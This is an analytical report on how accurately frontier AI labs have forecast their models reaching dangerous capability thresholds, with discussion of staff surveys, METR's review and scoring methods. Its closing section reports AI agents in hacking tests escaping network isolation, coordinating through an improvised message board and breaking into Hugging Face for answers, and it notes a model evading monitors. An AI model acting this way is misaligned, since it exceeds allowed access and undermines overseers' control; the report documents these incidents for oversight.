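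The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further by requiring signatories to predict when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so. Signatories can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions.

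Companies give the full framework to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. OpenAI (2026) published its summary, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May and described it as based on the Preparedness Framework. The summary defines the tiers but doesn't say when OpenAI expects to reach them. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold, which closely matches the summary's top tier for cyberattacks. If OpenAI gave regulators a date for that tier beforehand, they can now compare it with the outcome.

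According to the same document, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It treats an update as unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules, or if a stronger model is due within a month. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This record could be especially useful to later reviewers because staff have committed in advance to what would change their minds.

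### The three labs compared

The table divides an attention structure into the parts Ocasio identified, with a separate row for incentives. "Undisclosed" means the lab has not described the item in its published framework.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones; safety reviews between stages | Risk reports every three to six months; a research threshold that counts observed or expected progress | Alert thresholds below each critical level; safety case reviews |
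| Positions | Research leads for each hazard under a head of safety; Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety and compliance councils; membership undisclosed |
| Players with the final say | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version); board and Long-Term Benefit Trust informed | Google's governance bodies; power to overrule undisclosed |
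| Channels | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; summaries for staff on request | Risk reports and system cards; internal circulation | Response plans and published model reports; internal circulation undisclosed |
| Resources | Monitoring uses about 20% more computing power; budget for risk forecasting undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Incentives for accurate forecasts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
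| Time spent on risk in decision meetings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

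## How accurate have the labs' published risk forecasts been?

OpenAI and Anthropic have issued enough public warnings since early 2025 for outsiders to compare some of them with what happened next. In most of these cases, the lab later announced roughly what it had predicted. But the warnings came only days, weeks or a few months ahead, and none gave a date or a numerical probability. OpenAI seems to have given no comparable warning before it built its first model at the Critical level.

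In the table, lead time is the time between the forecast and the lab's announcement of the outcome. Nobody knows exactly when a model first had the forecast ability, but it was probably before the announcement, which would make the actual lead time shorter.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2025 | Anthropic: "substantial probability" that its next model may need stronger safeguards | May 2025: Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 those safeguards without determining whether it needs them | About 3 months | Useful but unconfirmed |
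| Feb. 25, 2025 | OpenAI: models will cross the High threshold in biology "in the near future" | July 17, 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High, without definitive evidence | 142 days | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| June 18, 2025 | OpenAI: "upcoming" models will reach High in biology | Same | 29 days | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Dec. 10, 2025 | OpenAI: planning as though each new model "could reach" High in cybersecurity | Feb. 5, 2026: OpenAI announces its first High model | 57 days | Sensible precaution, too vague to fail |
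| Jan. 23, 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive: High in cybersecurity "soon" | Same | 13 days | Correct, at short notice |
| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic: "very low" risk from misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Aug. 14, 2026: Anthropic says the risk in February was "low" | Not applicable | Miss |
| Aug. 7, 2026 | OpenAI: "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra | Sept. 1, 2026: OpenAI confirms it | 25 days | Justified precaution, but no known earlier forecast |
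| Early Nov. 2026 | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold | Nov. 10, 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met | About a week | Correct about the declaration; the pace of progress is still to be seen |

### The biology warnings of 2025

OpenAI gave its February 2025 warning in the safety report for deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the forecast. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He said OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High.

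Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model in the o3 family that can browse websites and run programs for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI had therefore correctly predicted its own decision, but its prediction about what models could do remained unproven.

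This distinction is easy to miss. By December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* was reporting that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate 'high'". In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* still described the company as "treating" its newest models as High in biology, which leaves open whether OpenAI had found proof by then.

Anthropic's forecast concerned ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its stronger set of protections against misuse and theft. At the time, a model needed these protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model well short of this threshold. In trials where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, nobody produced a convincing plan without critical failures, even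 with the model's help. But the model gave better advice on key steps and was starting to match or beat people on some automated tests. Anthropic based its forecast about the next model on this partial progress.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Opus 4 performed well enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so the company applied them while it continued to investigate.

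Anthropic's use of ASL-3 does not show that the forecast was right, because after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet the company had decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Suppose the forecast meant a 40% chance that Opus 4 would need ASL-3. If Anthropic was going to add the protections regardless, the fact that it added them leaves the chance at 40%. If it would have added them in only one of five cases where they weren't needed, their use would raise the chance to 77%. The test results are better evidence, as are reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

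Even so, the forecast was useful because it gave Anthropic about three months to build its protections and start correcting their faults. If Opus 4 did not need the protections, the downside was some extra computing and some wrongly blocked questions.

### High cyber capability

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking came after its models' scores rose sharply on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported an increase from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

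At that pace, scores would hit 100% in about six weeks. The trend could therefore show that models would soon saturate the test, but not when one would reach High. To reach High, a model must either develop working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

OpenAI said only that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High cybersecurity threshold. Axios reported this as a warning that upcoming models were "likely" to reach it. On January 23, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would reach the threshold "soon", according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) dates Altman's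 announcement of the first High model to February 5. That model was apparently GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model whose safeguards OpenAI extended to GPT-5.4 a month later, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* (2026).

### Astra

Six months later, OpenAI was dealing with the next level up, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

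In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI said it had run the relevant tests on Astra "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion "last night". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the conclusion was a preliminary assessment and not yet a rating.

The evidence for the September rating was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, staff built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer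 when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI does not seem to have predicted this in any of its main announcements before August. The December warning covered the High threshold but not the Critical one. On June 26, six weeks before the Astra announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that Sol did not cross the Critical threshold, but made no forecast for the next model. OpenAI's staff may have made one privately.

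In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and assembled some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not complete one by itself. These results suggested that a slightly better model might well do so, as in the earlier 20-step example. OpenAI could reasonably have warned in June that its next model had, say, a 20% chance of reaching Critical, which would have justified safeguards under the costs assumed earlier.

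Late notice matters more for Critical than for High because Critical models need protection during development. Staff were already using Astra by August 7, and OpenAI extended monitoring to all of its tool use only after the August 7 conclusion. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could bring them up to the new security standard.

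The tests also don't show how long Astra had been this capable. If a lab tests a model every four weeks and a new ability is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the ability will go unnoticed for two weeks on average.

OpenAI was partly prepared for Astra because it had started tightening security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in, rather than a forecast, had prompted it to pause some training for two weeks and begin isolating its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

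OpenAI had more time to prepare for Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the stronger protections in place when Astra went on sale on September 3. It also discloses that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to, so the forecast that those protections will be sufficient has not yet been tested under the hardest conditions.

The lab therefore seems to have detected the change well but forecast it poorly. Staff noticed the change within days, told the public the next day and were right to be worried. But while detection can protect the public from a model that is not yet on sale, it can't protect a lab from a model its staff have been using for weeks.

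### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing required before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Within days, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, a possibility METR had also raised.

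On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. As the threshold allows, it based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

However, the forecast is odd to score because it relies on expectations. In early November, Anthropic predicted that it might soon expect progress to double, and a week later it did expect that. The prediction was correct, but only about the company's own opinion. The expectation that progress will double is a separate forecast, which outsiders could score in a year or so if Anthropic published regular results from its capability index.

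A company about to sell shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, but listing a risk that never materializes usually does it little harm. S-1s therefore tend to say that risks "may" occur, and the wording of this one may reflect lawyers' caution as much as researchers' expectations.

### A clear miss

The clearest error in the record is the "very low" rating in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk to "low" in August. The original report had not considered the contractor platforms where Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off. Anthropic gave both ratings in words rather than numbers, so the size of the error is unknown.

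The February rating was wrong because it assumed protections that were not working. No catastrophe occurred, and Anthropic's review of the unfiltered conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, so scoring the rating by its outcome would have missed the error. When a harm is rare, checking a forecast's assumptions can reveal errors that the outcome does not.

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Forecasters should respond to new doubts this way, and the change does not show that the earlier rating was unreasonable when Anthropic made it.

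Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also produce forecasts. Unlike the other labs' warnings, the 2025 alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a natural deadline, the next round of testing. But an alert means only that a model might reach the critical level by then, so one round in which no model reached it would not prove the alert wrong.

### Why the record is hard to score

Labs choose which forecasts to publish. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Suppose a lab's staff make 40 forecasts and get half of them right. If the lab publishes eight correct forecasts and one wrong one, its public record will be 89% accurate.

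This can happen without dishonesty. Managers who don't want to alarm people on thin evidence may publish a warning only once tests of a nearly finished model support it. Their warnings will then usually be right but late, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The short lead times could therefore mean that labs foresee little, or that they foresee more than they publish.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to prove wrong. OpenAI's statement that each new model "could reach" High in cybersecurity would not have been false even if the company had rated no model High for two years. The two biology forecasts and the December cyber warning each came before the rating it described, but three successes prove little, because a forecaster who is right 70% of the time will get three independent forecasts right about a third of the time.

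A forecast can also turn out wrong because the lab acted on it. If a lab predicts that a model will reach the Critical level by September and pauses training in response, the model may not get there until October. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28, so any private forecast of when later versions of Astra would reach a given level may have been wrong for this reason.

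A warning can also make its own confirmation more likely. Once a lab has built safeguards for a High model, it can more easily call the next model High, and its staff have already told the public to expect it. Anthropic's decision to protect its next top model in advance is an extreme case, because it guaranteed an outcome that looked like confirmation.

### When the threshold changes

Labs may change the definitions their forecasts rely on before those forecasts can be checked. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but after the revision it applied to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models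 might give relevant threat actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The same models might have met the threshold under its old wording.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Almost any good research tool significantly helps a biologist, so the old threshold could have covered models that added little danger. If most groups can't develop a new weapon because they lack experts, the main concern is a model that can replace an expert.

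Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only this route. For example, if a team of experts has a 2% chance of developing a new pathogen, and a model raises this to 6% by speeding up their work and catching their mistakes, the model has tripled the danger from that team without replacing anyone on it. Mowshowitz found the reworded threshold for automated research harder to parse but acceptable, so he is objecting to this definition, not to revision in general.

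Rewording a threshold can change a forecast's score a lot. If someone at Anthropic had given a 70% chance that a model would cross the novel-weapons threshold by August, the squared error would be 0.09 under the old wording if the models did significantly help, but 0.49 under the new wording if they didn't meet it. Scoring by the original definition avoids this, but somebody has to keep judging models against a definition the lab has abandoned, and the lab has little reason to fund that work.

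Anthropic's commitments have changed in a similar way. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic's policy did not publicly define ASL-4 when the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic broke its promise if judged by the 2023 text, but a reader who accepts the revision may disagree.

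### Three forecasts, two scores

Scoring the labs' forecasts requires turning their words into probabilities. For example, a scorer might read OpenAI's "expect" in June 2025 as 80%, Anthropic's "substantial probability" as 40%, and OpenAI's December warning as 70%, in line with Axios' "likely". The scorer must also decide whether each forecast event happened.

| Forecast | Assumed probability | Squared error if it happened | Squared error if it did not |
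|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, June 2025 | 80% | 0.04 (a precautionary rating counts as High) | 0.64 (it does not count) |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, February 2025 | 40% | 0.36 (Opus 4 needed ASL-3) | 0.16 (it did not) |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, December 2025 | 70% | 0.09 (the deadline was three months) | 0.49 (the deadline was one month) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.43** |

A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the same three forecasts look fairly good in one column and worse than guessing in the other. The scores also depend on the assumed probabilities. If "substantial" meant 70% instead of 40%, the scores would be 0.07 and 0.54.

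These figures exclude Astra because OpenAI published no forecast in June. The company presumably didn't think Critical capability was likely in its next model, or it would have begun preparing sooner. If we treat the missing forecast as a probability of 5%, the squared error is 0.90, and adding it to the better column raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.35. Counting only published forecasts would leave out that error and so reward the lab for not publishing a forecast.

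## How much can a lab learn by surveying its own staff?

When a model saturates a lab's tests, the lab can still ask staff who use the model every day what it can do. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one of its entry-level researchers. The case is unusually well documented because METR later saw the questions and published a review of how Anthropic had used the answers.

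Anthropic could no longer use most of its tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It reported that the model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set the model scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence only below 0.6, a threshold the tests' designer had chosen by judgment. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. It thought the pace had been steady for about a year but had low confidence in this. Its judgment therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

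In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act). Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance jobs so that the sample would not be only enthusiasts. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

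Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the rule-out answer. Anthropic contacted the other five again and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or on reflection thought the model less likely to meet the threshold. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly gave the rule-out answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

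The staff's comments may have been more useful than the count because they described specific weaknesses, which "under 50%" does not. Staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities, and Anthropic can check its next model for both problems.

### What 16 answers can establish

Even if all 16 people had chosen the lowest answer from the start, Anthropic could not have told from the survey whether they each privately put the chance at 2% or at 45%, because either belief would have led to that answer. Under the costs assumed earlier, safeguards are worthwhile above 5%, so going without them would be justified at 2% but not at 45%.

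The sample was also small. If Anthropic had chosen people at random and 18% of its technical staff thought the model likely to qualify, a sample of 15 would have included none of them about 5% of the time (0.82^15). Fifteen people ruling the model out is therefore good evidence only that fewer than about one in five staff disagreed. In the first round, five of 16 people declined to rule the model out, which suggests more disagreement. The share among all staff could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%.

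More answers would narrow those ranges, but they would still measure what staff believe, not what the model can do. The 15 staff members' judgments were also not independent, because they used the same model with much the same tools, and some of their experience was with versions that Anthropic had not finished training. If their judgments had been independent, and each person had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of all 15 being wrong would have been about 1 in 70 million. But if better scaffolding could have unlocked an ability that nobody had seen, all 15 would have missed it.

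### METR's review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the coarse answer options as a significant issue, because an answer of "under 50%" leaves the risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR also doubts that staff could judge the most a model might achieve with better tools, especially if they had not used the model for long. It considers the sample size, wording and follow-up minor issues, meaning they are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

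Staff could tell from the wording what the survey was for. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction described their answers as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate the model's abilities. Cyert and colleagues' experiment gives some support to that concern, because subjects changed their estimates after learning only whether they were playing a cost analyst or a market analyst.

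METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word Anthropic had left out of its report. The omission made the result look stronger than it was, because a researcher could doubt that a few small fixes would be enough and still expect a determined team to succeed.

Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

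Selective follow-up can bias a survey even without any pressure. Suppose that eight of 16 people think a model is likely to qualify and eight think it unlikely, but two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count of "likely" answers is still eight, because the errors cancel out. If the lab contacts only the eight people who answered "likely", it finds two mistakes and lowers the count to six. Both corrections are accurate, but the count is now too low by two because the lab never finds the two people who answered "unlikely" by mistake.

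If as many as five of the 16 people Anthropic surveyed misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the other 11 might have too. Anthropic could have found out by contacting all 16.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. It also argued that even a perfect answer to the survey question would not have been enough, because AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose the direction of the research.

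Anthropic's forecast that Opus 4.6 would not replace researchers by May seems to have been right, but this is only weak evidence that the survey was a good way to make it. Few people outside the company seem to have expected otherwise, so a survey that always ruled out replacement would have done just as well.

The method had a harder test with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, four of the staff surveyed gave that model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that such estimates would fall after further discussion. They might well have, but a lab that expects discussion to lower only the worrying answers will tend to look for errors only in those answers. Todd also wrote that nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, omitting the five people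 who had at first answered otherwise.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiments. In early 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by about 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20%, but they had actually taken about 20% longer with AI.

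That slowdown is out of date, because AI tools have improved greatly since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat the measurement in a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and produced unreliable data. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not measure time reliably when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

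The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. If AI saves half of all developers 50% of their time and the other half 10%, the average saving is 30%. If the developers who benefit most refuse to give it up, the trial will show an average saving of only 10%. So the early trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but not of how much AI helps them today.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but that speedup adds little value if the project did not need the display.

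The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents gave noticeably different answers even to two questions that METR had meant to be roughly equivalent, so wording alone can change a result considerably.

METR had other reasons to think the answers were too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they were better calibrated or had overcorrected. Respondents also remembered being 1.3 times as productive with AI in March 2025, around the time when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. However, the respondents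 and those developers did different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

Reports from Anthropic's staff have risen much faster:

| Period | People asked | Typical reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff, about Opus 4.6 | 2 times (range 1.3 to 8) |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, mostly outside the labs | 3 times for speed, 1.4 to 2 times for value |
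| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, about the best internal model | About 12 times |

Todd was skeptical of the earlier figures, partly because heavy users of AI were more likely to respond. Todd also cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research that the true gain in labor productivity was about 1.6 times. The trend may be more reliable than the levels, because if staff always exaggerate by the same factor, a rise from 2 to 12 still means a sixfold improvement. But part of the rise is exaggeration if enthusiasm grows with each new model.

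The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls that METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff voted with emoji and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Colleagues can usually see each other's emoji, so early votes may influence later ones. A few enthusiasts can also dominate the average. If nine people report a threefold gain and a tenth reports a 93-fold gain, the mean is 12-fold.

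A 12-fold gain is also hard to take literally. Someone who does everything 12 times faster finishes eight hours of work in 40 minutes. If one of those hours went to meetings and waiting for results, and still does, the person can't finish the same work more than eight times as fast, however good the AI is. The staff may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI.

Some evidence comes from measured output rather than anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. The assumption matters a lot because the eightfold increase shrinks to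 fourfold if AI agents write twice as many lines to do the same job.

### Why personal speed is not the pace of progress

Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, Anthropic's models would not be improving 12 times as fast. Models get better partly because researchers improve training methods and partly because labs use more computing power, which researchers also need to test their ideas. Brinsa points out that someone can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

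Cotra estimates the size of the gap with a simple economic model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. AI helps people find better algorithms, but the supply of computing power still only triples, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast as usual for overall progress to double.

Suppose also that discoveries depend equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If the computing power stays on its usual path, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the speed-up in labor. The overall pace is then the average of the two sources of progress:

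pace = (1 + √labor speed-up) / 2

| Labor speed-up | Rate of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

With somewhat different assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would at first take a labor speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough figure for October is 10 times.

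This is close to what the staff reported, and METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The agreement is some evidence that the polls were not wildly wrong. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a much smaller speed-up could fit equally well under a different guess about how much computing power matters.

The table also shows that if staff report a 12-fold gain when the true figure is 4, the model gives a pace of 2.2 instead of 1.5. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, so this error would make the company appear to have crossed it when it hadn't. An equally large underestimate could hide a real doubling.

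### What Anthropic changed by August

In February, Anthropic mainly asked whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. By August 2026, it was also estimating how much AI had sped up its research. That estimate is closer to what its threshold measures, and it addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate before AI fully replaced any researcher.

Anthropic also had a scored test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Scores in this range leave room to detect further improvement, and interpreting them doesn't require follow-up questions to staff.

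But the August measurements of Model 2 conflicted. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but much further ahead on the substitution test. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills. If so, the substitution test is the better guide to automated research. Choosing between the two measures still takes judgment, but outsiders can see both results and argue about them.

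### How to design a better survey

METR does not want labs to abandon surveys. They are cheap, and they can cover aspects of research that no test captures. In its review of the February report, it recommended that Anthropic:

- let staff give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)"
- survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long
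- use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule out a capability

Letting staff answer in percentages could change a decision. Suppose 12 of 16 people answer 2%, three answer 10% and one answers 60%. On Anthropic's form, 15 of the 16 would have chosen the lowest option. But the average is about 7%, which is above the 5% at which safeguards become worthwhile under the earlier assumptions. Percentages would also let the lab calculate each person's Brier score over several models and give more weight to the best forecasters, much as Leitax weighted its departments.

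For questions about productivity, METR advises labs to ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly argues that estimates of how much AI accelerates current work are of little use because AI changes what work a company does. The commenter also suggests that outsiders could write the questions, since labs may not know what to ask or have time to work it out.

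METR would also rather survey managers and productivity researchers than individual staff, because these people decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile and may give more grounded answers. This advice is less certain. Managers can compare several people's output, but at Nokia their subordinates misled them. A lab could survey the two groups separately and look into any large difference between their answers.

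In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but nobody had to follow through, and some named sums larger than their estimated pay. METR also suggests that future surveys actually take away some participants' access for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully and let a lab compare their work with and without AI. The lab would have to choose those participants at random and keep them from dropping out, or it would run into the same problem as METR's second trial.

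METR also hopes to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could ask them then whether it had. This would identify people who always expect too much or too little, but only relative to their own later impressions. A lab could also check its staff's forecasts against its records of experiments, code and model performance, which METR's respondents mostly could not provide.

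## Why have labs overlooked hazards in their own operations?

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber capability in GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) took administrator control of an internal service during one of the company's hacking tests, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The two facts are compatible because a capability forecast covers what a model can do, not whether the lab's test environment can contain it or whether anyone has switched on the filters.

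Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed four hazards that came from their own procedures.

| Hazard | First noticeable | When the lab recognized it | What prompted the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a flattering version of GPT-4o | Before release in April 2025, when some testers felt uneasy | Within days of release | Users' reactions |
| Anthropic leaves biology filters off for contractors | May 2025 | By April 2026 | Not reported |
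| Anthropic's models attack real organizations during tests | January 2026 | July 24, 2026, for three incidents; August for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure, then a request for records |
| OpenAI's agents break out of tests and into Hugging Face | May 2026 | July 19–20, 2026 | A security alert |

### Three warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's hacking tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. The first signs had appeared two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents on an internal software service, which gradually became an improvised message board. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

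On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a hacking test would have been an innocent explanation for activity that looked like hacking.

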